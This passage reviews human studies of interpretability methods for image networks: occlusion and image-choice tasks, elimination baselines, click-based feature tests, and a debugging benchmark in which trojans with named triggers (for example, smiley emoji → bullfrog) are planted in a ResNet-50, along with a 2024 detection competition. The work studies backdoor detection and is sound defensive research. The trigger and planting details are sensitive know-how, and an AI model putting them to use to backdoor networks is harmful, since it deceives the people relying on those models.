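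### What a fixed patch can separate

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part of the image that drives the activation. Each side of the patch is 40% of the image's width, so it covers about a sixth of the image. In many photographs, a patch that hides a dog's eyes also hides most of its face. A participant who thinks the unit responds to eyes and one who thinks it responds to faces would therefore choose the same copy. The experiment tests whether people can find the important region of a photograph, but only sometimes whether they can distinguish two features within it. Smaller patches, or patches cut to the outline of an eye, would come closer to the example that motivated the experiment.

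The patch takes the average colour of the area it covers, so it removes shapes and textures but keeps the overall colour. Covering part of a lawn would therefore hardly change the activation of a unit that responds to plain areas of green. A patch of a different colour would test such units better.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the patches made the photographs so unnatural that the network behaved abnormally. They compared the network's five most likely classes before and after adding a patch, and these overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This rules out a general breakdown, but sharing some of the top five classes is a lenient criterion. They also confirmed that the references seldom had the same class label as the query photograph, so people could not solve the task just by matching classes.

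They describe the experiment as one possible test of causal understanding, and recommend testing other interventions, more units, other networks and other kinds of visualisation. Their result covers 18 units of one network and the standard method of Olah and colleagues, so a better visualisation method might still help people more.

### A test of MACO

Fel and colleagues tested this possibility with their own method, MACO. They recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned them at random to four conditions. One group saw visualisations made with the standard method, two saw MACO images, and a control group saw none. One of the MACO groups saw the images with a transparency mask, which fades out areas that the optimisation hardly changed, and the other saw them without it. The researchers excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance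 from their analysis.

The units represented 19 ImageNet classes, including peacock, broccoli, hot dog and cowboy boot, in the last layers of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Each participant completed 57 trials, one for each combination of class and network, with four reference visualisations instead of nine.

Fel and colleagues first tested the original patch placement on 42 people, who chose correctly in 83% of trials even without visualisations. For a class unit, the patch that leaves the highest activation often lies on the background, so people can often answer correctly by choosing the patch that leaves the main object visible. In the main experiment, one patch still covered the area where it lowered the activation most. The other now covered either an object of a different class in the same photograph or another part of the same object.

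This made the rule about the main object much less useful, but it also means we cannot compare the scores directly with those from 2021. A lower score could reflect the harder choice of patches or the different units and networks. We can still compare the four groups with each other, because they all did the same kind of trial.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes another way to prevent easy answers, in a task without patches. It used crops from different photographs as the two options and matched them for similarity to a target image, but only one crop activated the unit. Participants therefore could not succeed simply by choosing the crop that looked more like the target.

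Fel and colleagues analysed their results in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The last column below converts the differences into percentages, assuming for illustration a trial that someone in the control group would get right 60% of the time.

| Visualisations | Log-odds above the control group | Chance of a correct answer, if 60% without images |
|---|---|---|
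| Standard method | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than either the standard method or no images. They did not differ significantly from each other, so there is no evidence that the mask helps.

The standard method did not differ significantly from showing no images, but the data don't support Fel and colleagues' stronger conclusion that it fails to help people understand deeper models. The estimated benefit of 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true benefit could be close to zero or twice as large. In the 2021 experiment, the rise from 60% to 67% is 0.30 in log-odds. The two results are compatible with the same small benefit, although only one was significant. The tasks differ too much for the similarity between the estimates to mean much.

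The study does show that a better visualisation method can help people more. Participants did not choose which images they saw, the task had right answers, and MACO had a clear advantage over the standard method. The automated scores had also ranked MACO higher, but agreement on one comparison between two methods is weak evidence that the scores are valid.

It is unclear how far the finding extends, because all the units stood for named classes. When one patch covers a hot dog and the other covers a different object, a participant only has to recognise a hot dog in the visualisation. The words "hot dog" might have worked just as well, and the name of a class unit is already known without a visualisation. Trials in which both patches cover parts of the same object are more informative, since participants cannot tell from the class name which part matters. Separate scores for these trials would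 show whether MACO images helped people understand the network's behaviour or only helped them guess the class.

There was also no group with natural exemplars, so we don't know whether MACO, which did better than the standard method, would also do better than photographs. In 2021, photographs had been as useful as feature visualisations in the occlusion task, and they take far less effort to produce.

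Participants found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than the other two networks. This result includes the control group, so it may be due as much to the patches and photographs as to the visualisations. Fel and colleagues also tried a statistical model in which the benefit of each method could vary between networks, but they chose a simpler model that scored 11,481 against 11,482 on a criterion where lower is better. Their estimates are therefore averages over the three networks, and MACO's benefit for the vision transformer could be larger or smaller.

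*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the MACO study, suggests repeating it with meaningful directions in a layer's activation space instead of individual neurons. These directions have no official names, so participants could not rely on the class. If a direction corresponds to a single feature more often than a neuron does, the experiment would also be a fairer test of the visualisations, because a person cannot be expected to summarise a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

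### VITAL and the missing control group

Görgün and colleagues returned to hidden units in a small experiment on their own method, VITAL. They followed the protocol of the two earlier studies and used 42 participants, four class units and nine randomly chosen hidden units of ResNet-50.

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 90% | 87% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
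| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |

VITAL came first or joint first, and participants were most confident with it. The exact percentages for hidden units are consistent with 126 answers per method, of which 6 were wrong with VITAL, 14 with MACO and 16 with the standard method. Even if the answers were independent, two equally good methods would show a gap as large as the one between VITAL and MACO about 6% of the time. The answers came from only nine units, so a couple of unusual units could account for much of the difference.

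A larger problem with the high scores is that Görgün and colleagues report no group without images, so we cannot tell how many of the correct answers came from the visualisations and how many from the photographs. People scored 87% with the standard method here but 67% in 2021, so these trials were probably much easier. In the pilot study by Fel and colleagues, people had reached 83% on class units with no visualisations.

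## What the prediction tasks leave out, and newer tasks that correct them

In the image-choice task, the reference images that activate the unit least can reveal the answer, which may inflate people's scores. Colin and colleagues measured this effect in their control experiment on two of the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues compared, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

### Choosing correctly by elimination

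Their example is a unit whose least activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can use this to reject the wrong query image without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common.

When photographs from the middle of the ranking replaced the strongly activating references, 62 participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% range 58.1 to 62.0), and 46 participants scored 53.6% for the transformer (51.3 to 55.9). These baselines differ by 6.4 points, about four times the standard error if we treat the trials as independent.

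People most likely scored above 50% by elimination, although the experiment does not prove it. The query images alone might have helped a little, but participants in the original GoogLeNet experiment scored close to 50% when they saw only those images. It is also uncertain how much people use elimination in an ordinary trial, where the other side of the screen has better information.

Automated tests of explanations for language models have a similar problem. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a rule that used only the marks on the test passages, not the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative items) of 0.979. The language models that normally do the scoring reached 0.838. But they rarely followed one such cue in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer, so the existence of a shortcut does not show that language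 models use it, and the same may be true of people.

### Whether the order of the two networks reverses

Zimmermann and colleagues had found scores of about 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 to 27 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that ViT-B/32 ranks above ResNet-50.

Subtraction is only one way to make the correction. Under the formula for guessing, k = 2p − 1, people knew the answer in 66% of the original trials for ResNet-50 and 60% for the transformer. In the control experiment, they knew it in 20% and 7%. How many trials could they have solved from the strongly activating images alone? That depends on how far these trials overlap with the ones they could solve by elimination:

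| Overlap between the two kinds of solvable trial | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 53% |
| As much as if the two were unrelated | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Complete | 66% | 60% |

With no overlap, each figure is twice the lead over the baseline, and the transformer comes out ahead. If the two are unrelated, the figure is the lead divided by the gap between the baseline and 100, for example (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) for ResNet-50, and the networks are practically tied. With complete overlap, the networks return to their original order. The overlap seems likely to be greater than in the middle row, because a unit with dogs on one side and humans on the other is easy to solve from either side.

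The 3.4-point difference between the two leads may also be due to sampling error. If each original score is accurate to within about two points, as the control scores are, the difference between the leads is accurate only to within about four.

The evidence therefore firmly establishes the baseline problem, but not the reversal. The baseline problem mainly affects comparisons between networks with close scores. If two networks both score 80%, but one has a baseline of 60% and the other 50%, then on the assumption in the middle row, people could solve 50% of the trials for the first network and 60% for the second from the strongly activating images. The finding that scale does not make networks much easier to interpret could still hold after corrections of this size, but a ranking of the nine networks could not, since seven of the baselines are unknown. Measures built on these scores have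 the same weakness. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), for instance, uses the percentage of people who choose correctly to measure how interpretable a neuron is.

### Synthetic and natural references after the correction

Answering by elimination may also have been easier with natural exemplars than with feature visualisations. In the natural condition, the low-activation references and the wrong query image came from the low end of the same ranking, so the wrong answer was practically another example of those references. In the synthetic condition, the low-activation references were optimised images, which probably made their resemblance to the wrong query image harder to see.

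Nobody has measured the baseline separately for the two conditions, but we can calculate a case that is unfavourable to natural exemplars. Suppose that elimination gives a baseline of 60% with natural exemplars and doesn't help with synthetic images, and that no trial can be solved both by elimination and from the strongly activating images. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the scores of 92% for natural exemplars and 82% for synthetic images would then both correspond to 64% of trials solved from the strongly activating images, so natural exemplars would have no advantage. In the second experiment, participants would still have solved more trials this way with natural exemplars (62%) than with synthetic images (44%).

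In a more direct check, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no low-activation images, so they could not answer by elimination. They still scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a feature visualisation. This supports the original finding that photographs help more, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because adding the other 17 images had helped people more with photographs than with feature visualisations, and part of that extra help may have come from elimination.

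The correction does not change the result of the 2021 occlusion experiment, in which natural exemplars and feature visualisations were equally useful. That task had no low-activation references, and its baseline came from the group that saw no references.

### Matching categories, and replacing neurons with learned directions

An experimenter can also make elimination harder instead of correcting for it afterwards. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) did this by matching the categories of the images on the two sides of the screen. If the strongly activating references showed monkeys and birds, the program looked for monkeys and birds among the 400 photographs that activated the unit least. If the exact ImageNet label was not available, it used a broader category. This worked for all but one of the units.

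The main purpose of the experiments was to find out whether people understand learned directions in a layer's activation space better than single neurons. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each row of A holds the layer's activations for one image, each column of D is a direction, and Z records how strongly each direction is present in each image. Z and D have no negative entries, so the method builds activations only by adding parts. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, learnt ten directions from the layer's activations on them, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They then ran the image-choice task on 80 neurons from each network and their matching directions, using only photographs as references.

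| Network and low-activation images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 |
| ResNet-50, matched by category | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 |
| VGG16, matched by category | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 |

The ± figures are 95% ranges. Each row comes from a separate experiment with about 130 participants, half of whom saw neurons and half directions.

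Learned directions were easier than neurons in all three experiments. For ResNet-50, matching the categories increased their advantage from about five points to nine, so elimination by category cannot explain it. Matching lowered the score for neurons by less than three points, so either people had not relied much on categories or the matching did not remove the shortcut. Colin and colleagues suspect the second explanation is at least partly right, because they looked through the trials and judged the matching only partly successful.

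The scores for ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly with neurons, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher with directions (p = .016). Its directions were also spread over more neurons, as we would expect if it relied more on superposition. If so, testing single neurons could underestimate how understandable the network is.

However, the procedure gives the directions an advantage. Each direction represents only the most common pattern among a neuron's top photographs, while the neuron may respond to several, so the direction is easier to understand. The directions still mattered to the networks, whose decisions depended on them at least as much as on the neurons. Learning directions from the activations of the whole layer would make the comparison fairer, as Colin and colleagues recommend for future work.

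These experiments do not show whether directions make feature visualisations more useful. Testing that would require showing people optimised images for both neurons and directions.

### Wrong options that resemble the right one

Two photographs from the same category may still have little in common, so a participant might choose correctly with only a vague idea of what activates the unit. A stricter task would use two query images that look alike but differ in how strongly they activate the unit.

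In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reports that 82% of 722 expert-labelled language-model features shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Such a label can correctly predict when a feature is active without distinguishing it from similar features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of the stricter test, in which some of the wrong options are passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under test.

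Gu and colleagues built a comparable test for images. They drew 1,000 sparse autoencoder features at random for each combination of dataset and vision model, after excluding features that were never active, those active on more than 0.1% of images, and those with more than 20% of their activation on the background. For each feature, they found five pairs of photographs that the vision model represented as very similar overall but that activated the feature to very different degrees. The judge, which had to pick the photograph with the higher activation, was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra. It received different kinds of evidence about the feature:

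| Evidence about the feature | Average correct over eight combinations |
|---|---|
| Written description | 63.6% |
| Photographs with high activation | 66.8% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 67.5% |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 71.7% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 72.7% |

Gu and colleagues generate the reconstructions by raising and lowering a feature's value. These images improved the score by about one point on average, although they lowered it for one of the vision models on ImageNet. Low-activation photographs improved the average score by about five points.

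This complicates the case against low-activation images. Two very similar photographs are hard to tell apart by category, so the gain suggests that low-activation images can also show which detail matters. For example, if the strongly activating birds all have dense spots and the weakly activating birds have sparse ones, comparing them suggests that spot density matters. The original task may be flawed more because its two query images are so different than because it uses low-activation references. Repeating the control with references from the middle of the ranking would test this. If the similar pairs prevent elimination, the score should stay near 50%.

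### Clicking where a feature is active

In 2026, Colin and colleagues removed the answer options. In the first of their two tasks, a participant studies an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature and then clicks where the feature should be active in a new photograph. Because there is only one photograph, the participant can't answer by ruling out another image.

A heatmap of the new photograph supplies the right answer. The researchers made it with RISE, a method that hides many random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. They then smoothed the heatmap and calculated the percentile p of the clicked point, which is the share of the image with a lower value. Percentiles alone would not be comparable between features, since some are active in one small spot and others over half the image. The score therefore also uses m, the percentile of the heatmap's average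 value:

s = p/(2m) if p is below m

s = 1/2 + (p − m)/(2(1 − m)) otherwise

A click scores about 0 on the lowest point, 0.5 on a point of average value, and 1 on the highest point. Suppose a feature is concentrated in a small area, so that 80% of the image lies below the average and m is 0.8. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75. If the feature is spread more evenly and m is 0.5, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

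Random clicks would not usually average 0.5, the score Colin and colleagues describe as chance. A share m of them would land below the average value and score 0.25 on average, and the rest would average 0.75. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.5 only if m is 0.5. For the concentrated feature, with m at 0.8, it is 0.35. The baseline for guessing still depends on the feature, but here treating 0.5 as chance makes models with concentrated features look worse.

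People do not click at random. In the occlusion task, simple rules such as keeping the main object visible scored almost as well as people who had studied references, so someone who always clicks on the main object might do well here too. The choice of features makes this more likely. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three features that mattered most to a model's prediction, and these will often lie on the object that gives the photograph its label. Every participant saw an explanation, so the study did not measure how well people would click without one.

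A person can also score well on the task with an imprecise idea of what a feature responds to. Someone who thinks a feature responds to a dog's face may click close to the eyes, and so score well even if the feature responds only to eyes. But on a photograph where a click on the face can land far from the eyes, such as a close-up, clicking could distinguish these ideas better than the fixed patches of the occlusion task.

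### Describing a feature in words

In the second task, participants write a short description of the feature, which is then scored automatically in two ways. For the first score, CLIP compares the description with small crops from the nine photographs that activate the feature most, each centred on the point of highest activation. Using crops instead of full photographs favours more precise descriptions. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" matched the full photographs equally well (0.312), but on the crops the more specific description scored 0.290 and the other 0.261. The chance level is 0.19, the average score for descriptions paired with images of a different feature.

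Colin and colleagues call this score plausibility. It measures whether the words fit the photographs, not whether they correctly describe the feature. If all nine crops show feathers next to a beak, "beak" will score well even if the feature responds only to feathers. They acknowledge that an outside model cannot supply the true meaning of a feature. To check that the result did not depend on the particular model, they tried six others that match images with text, and the two networks trained on labels again scored highest and SigLIP lowest.

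The second score, agreement, measures whether people draw the same conclusion from the images. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. People may all draw the same wrong conclusion, so the two scores are most informative together, for instance when people agree on a description that does not fit the crops.

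### Results for six vision transformers

The analysis covers 13,400 clicks and descriptions from 377 people who had passed the practice and attention checks. These are the median scores for each model:

| Model | Training | Clicking (%) | Match between words and crops | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
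| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The last four models are foundation models, meaning they were trained on broad data for use in many tasks. All four scored significantly below ViT-B, which is about the same size, on the clicking task and on both description scores. On clicking, however, DINOv3 and CLIP came within a point of the smaller ViT-S.

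The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. ViT-B still led DINOv2 and SigLIP by a large margin. It is therefore fairly safe to say that people find DINOv2 and SigLIP harder to interpret than ViT-B, but less safe to extend that claim to all foundation models.

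The features themselves may also depend on the sparse autoencoder's random start. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different start, they found matches for 84% of DINOv2's features but only about half of those from CLIP and DINOv3. Counting only the matched features changed no model's clicking score by more than 3.3 points, and both label-trained models stayed ahead of all four foundation models.

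Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that might explain the differences. Models whose features were more concentrated within an image tended to have higher clicking scores (correlation 0.91), a closer match between words and crops (0.99) and more agreement (0.82). This makes sense because a concentrated feature gives people a definite place to look. Models that grouped objects into broad categories much as people do also tended to score higher. Those correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset, but 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant on a second. Image classification accuracy did not correlate significantly with any of the three scores.

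All of these correlations come from the same six models, so one unusual model could change any of them. The paper presents them as rank correlations, but six values without ties cannot produce a rank correlation of 0.91, so some are probably ordinary correlations, which are more sensitive to a single extreme value. The researchers also tested 11 properties against three scores, which gave them 33 chances to find a correlation. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to count as significant, so a non-significant result does not rule out a relationship. For example, the ability to divide an image into objects correlated at −0.77 with the match between words and crops. This result is weak evidence that interpretability has nothing to do with capability, since it is equally compatible with a trade-off between the two.

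### How the same tasks could compare visualisation methods

The study compares models, but every participant saw a MACO image, natural exemplars and heatmaps together, so we can't tell whether the MACO images helped, made no difference or misled people. A participant could have ignored the MACO image and clicked on whatever the heatmaps highlighted in the exemplars.

The same tasks could compare methods if experimenters randomly assigned people to different explanations of the same features. One group would see exemplars with heatmaps, and another would also see a feature visualisation. The difference in their performance would measure what the visualisation adds. A third group would see only the visualisation, to test how much it conveys by itself. A fourth would see no explanation, to test how well people do by clicking on the main object.

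Some photographs in the clicking task should show a feature and the thing it usually appears with in separate places. For example, if a photograph showed a feather on a table beside a plucked bird, the participant's click would show whether they had learnt to look for feathers or for birds.

Descriptions would need a different score, because comparing them with crops from the exemplars favours people who have seen those exemplars. The experimenters could give each description to a new participant, who would use it to choose between two similar photographs. This would measure whether the description helps someone predict the feature's activation, and would work equally well for descriptions based on synthetic and natural images.

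A pilot study by Colin and colleagues suggests that such an experiment should test many features rather than collect many answers per feature. They simulated smaller studies by drawing from their data on 80 neurons of DINOv2. Scores from 30 neurons typically varied by 0.014 around the full result, while scores from all 80 neurons, with three answers about one image each, varied by 0.028. With 60 neurons, the variation fell to 0.006, but this overstates the precision because those 60 made up three quarters of the data they were compared with. For 60 neurons drawn from a whole network, the variation would be about twice as large, which is still small enough to detect a difference of five points between two kinds of explanation, provided that both groups saw the same features.

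## Debugging tests with planted faults

Auditors usually start with a whole network and want to know whether some unexpected input will make it fail, which is quite different from predicting where one feature is active. Real faults are a poor test of whether visualisations help with this, because nobody knows how many there are to find. Experimenters can instead plant a fault in a network and check whether a visualisation helps people find it.

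The fault is usually a trojan, which links a trigger to a wrong output. A network might classify photographs normally but call anything with a smiley face on it a bullfrog. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used such faults to compare methods that synthesise images. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues explain that the experimenters know the right answer, that participants must predict how the network handles unfamiliar features, and that the task resembles real debugging.

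Researchers can also use a trojan to test the claim that optimisation, unlike natural exemplars, can reveal features missing from the available photographs, such as a pasted smiley face.

### Twelve faults in one network

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognise. The last column of the table below shows how often each trigger produced the wrong answer on photographs the network had not been trained on.

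| Type | Trigger and wrong answer | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted onto the photograph | Smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style: the whole photograph redrawn in the look of another image | Jaguar → vizsla (a dog breed); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin monkey | 82–100% |
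| Natural object: something that happens to be in the scene | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

Four of the faults need both a trigger and a particular kind of photograph. The green star, for example, only works on a photograph of a wallet. On photographs without triggers, the network was 2.9 percentage points less accurate than before the faults were planted, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal little about what was wrong.

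The comparison covered seven existing methods and two new ones. Four of the existing methods were feature visualisations, which differed in the units they visualised and in their parameterisation, the way the program describes the image while optimising it. The researchers visualised either the output unit of the wrong class or the ten units in the layer before it whose activation, when doubled, most raised that class's output. The parameterisation was either the standard one of Olah and colleagues, which uses Fourier components, or a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. With a CPPN, the optimiser changes the network's weights instead of the pixels, which favours smooth, connected shapes.

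The other three existing methods are closer to the auditor's question because they look for what someone could add to a photograph to make the network give this wrong answer. TABOR comes from security research and is designed to reconstruct triggers. The adversarial patch method optimises a small picture until it changes the classification wherever it is pasted. Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but the search covers only what an image generator can produce.

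Casper and colleagues developed both of their new methods from this last one. The first retrains the generator itself so that it can supply many different patches. The second, SNAFUE, uses synthetic patches to search about 265,000 natural images for ones that affect the network similarly, then shows people those images.

For each fault, the researchers generated 100 images with every method and kept the ten that did best on the method's own objective. A participant saw these ten and chose which of eight options the images resembled. The options were pictures for patch and style faults and words for natural-object faults, and the wrong ones were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Each of the nine methods had 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000. Nobody took more than one survey.

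A guesser would be right 12.5% of the time. To see how precise the scores are, count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and let p be the probability that a participant is right. One answer has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent answers has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, because it equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². With 100 answers, the standard error is therefore at most √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five points. For guessers it is 3.3 points, so a score on a single fault must reach about 19% to be two standard errors above chance.

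### Which images led people to the trigger

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four faults of each type and over all 12.

| Images shown | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, output unit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, inner units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, output unit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
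| Feature visualisation, CPPN, inner units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With the Fourier parameterisation, feature visualisations were no better than guessing. With CPPN images of the output unit, 97% of participants identified the smiley face and 83% the fork. Both results are for the same units in the same network, so the 25-point gap comes from how the program represents the image during optimisation. MACO had also beaten the standard method in the occlusion task. A test of feature visualisation is therefore always partly a test of the method used to produce the images.

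The Fourier result may be specific to the settings. Casper and colleagues used an existing software library without adapting it, and some runs for inner units failed and left only grey squares. Görgün and colleagues' results also suggested that the standard method may optimise badly on ResNet-50, so the low scores do not rule out that Fourier images could reveal a trojan.

Pictures of inner units helped less than pictures of output units, at least with CPPN. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, so pictures of single units mostly add distracting features. The comparison covers only one way of choosing the inner units, but it matches the auditor's problem, since ten units that support "goose" will mostly relate to geese.

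With the best method, robust feature-level adversaries, participants answered correctly 47% of the time on average, but accuracy differed greatly by type of fault. On the eight patch and natural-object faults, they were right 65% of the time with this method and 53% with CPPN images of the output unit. For each of these eight faults, at least one method led 69% or more of the participants to the right answer. On the style faults, almost every method scored near chance, and Casper and colleagues conclude that none was successful.

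The results also bear on Olah and colleagues' doubt about whether the content of generator-made images comes from the generator or the network. A generator contains no information about this network's confusion of forks with cicadas, so when 98% of people recognise a fork in a patch optimised for "cicada", that information must have come from the network.

Some scores are harder to interpret because no group answered without images. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like random noise, yet 47% of participants correctly chose the strawberry and 45% the jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the others. With CPPN images of the output unit, none of the 100 participants chose the correct answer, wood grain. If they had all been guessing, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 600,000, so the images must have made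 people favour a wrong option.

Seeing all nine sets of images raised the average to 49%, which is not significantly above the best single method. Casper and colleagues still recommend a toolbox of different methods, because each favours different kinds of image and it is hard to predict which will work. The scores for single faults support the second reason better than the first. Participants who saw everything identified the smiley face 70% of the time, compared with 97% for those who saw only the CPPN images. Using the best method for each fault would have given an average of 72%, but only someone who already knew the triggers could have picked it. A toolbox would be more useful if people could tell which images to trust.

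Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods, which produce saliency maps. Even on photographs that contained the trigger, only occlusion consistently marked it better than a simple edge detector did.

### CLIP as the judge

Surveys of 1,000 people are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also ran the same test with CLIP. They converted CLIP's similarity scores between a visualisation and each of the eight options into confidences that add up to 100%. The average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method, while people's scores ranged from 12% to 47%.

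People's accuracy and CLIP's average confidence measure slightly different things. A judge that gives the right option 20% and every other option less would be correct but would score only 20% on confidence. For most methods, the program also averaged CLIP's confidence over ten separate images, whereas people could compare all ten and look for what they shared. But some differences are too large for this to explain. With the best images for the fork, 98% of people gave the right answer, while CLIP's average confidence in the fork was at most 5% for every method. CLIP did much better on the sandwich, reaching 95%.

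Casper and colleagues conclude that trials with people are the best standard until automated judges improve. CLIP and people agreed on the best method in the naming experiment by Görgün and colleagues, but those images showed ordinary classes. Images of a trojan are harder to judge because they have to combine the trigger with whatever else activates the class, so CLIP and people may not agree on them.

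### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a public contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) offered $4,000 for the best method that beat the 49% scored by the nine earlier methods combined. Teams had to submit their code and ten images or captions for each of the 12 faults. The organisers then surveyed 100 people in the same way as before.

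In a second challenge, the network contained four more natural-object faults whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Teams could use any means to name the triggers, but they had one guess per fault and no list of options.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries. Yun's team retrained an image generator to produce patches, as in the earlier benchmark, but also compared the faulty network's predictions with those of a clean one. Moore's team used a method called FEUD, which optimised a patch, described it in words with help from CLIP, and used a diffusion model to turn the patch and description into a more readable picture. Nicolson's TextCAVs measured how strongly each class depended on each of a long list of concepts, and reported those that mattered more to the faulty network than to a clean one. It produced no pictures.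 Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation, the entry closest to ordinary feature visualisation, optimised the pixels for the output unit with only weak regularisation. Nguyen entered the secret challenge with SNAFUE.

The rankings come from MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the contest's web page:

| Entry | Main contest | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| Yun's team, retrained generator | 1st, new record | 4 of 4 |
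| Moore's team, FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | – | 1 of 4 |

Yun's team broke the 49% record with a single method, so the low scores of 2023 did not show the limit of what synthetic images can convey. Tagade and Rumbelow, who came last in the main contest, describe a problem that fits their result. Maximising the score of a class tended to bring out its strong, ordinary features and hide subtler ones such as the trigger. They changed the objective to reduce this tendency, but it remained visible, and they expect it to make the method hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

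The contestants' result in the secret challenge is more encouraging for feature visualisation. They correctly identified the spoon, carrot and chair triggers, but guessed a Christmas tree when the trigger was a potted plant. This is some of the best evidence that synthetic images can help someone find a fault nobody has described to them. However, the contestants were experts using their own methods, and they knew that each trigger was an everyday object and which class it produced.

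SNAFUE scored 77% on natural objects in the multiple-choice survey, but it led to only one correct guess here. For the fault that produced "punching bag", Nguyen guessed boxing gloves. The method is known to sometimes return things related to the target class instead of the trigger, and that seems to have happened in this case.

The two entries that named all four triggers were also the two that compared the model with a clean network. With five entries, this may be a coincidence, but the comparison should help because a clean network shares the features that normally indicate a lawn mower, and subtracting them leaves the spoon. An auditor who receives a model from someone else may have no clean version to compare it with.

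*TextCAVs* (2024), the paper on Nicolson's method, presents the four correct guesses as a sign that the method could support interactive debugging. For an ordinary ResNet-50, however, the paper judges the method by whether the concepts listed for each class are related to that class. This test shows whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it would expose a fault, because the useful concept in the secret challenge was the one unrelated to the class.

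Style faults remained unsolved. In one entry, for which Moore and Shriver published captions with their code, the captions for the smiley face, green star and doughnut described the trigger fairly accurately. But the caption for the jaguar style, which produces the dog breed vizsla, described a dog in the grass, and the caption for elephant skin, which produces "ice cream", described a plate of food with bananas. In these two cases, the method seems to have found something close to the target class instead of the trigger, even though it penalises images that resemble that class.

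Casper and colleagues suggest that style faults may be so hard to identify because current methods cannot show a style, or because people cannot recognise one from the images. A survey could help distinguish these explanations by showing participants examples that have the style and asking them the same question. If they still failed, a better visualisation method would not help.

### Comparing abnormal networks with normal ones

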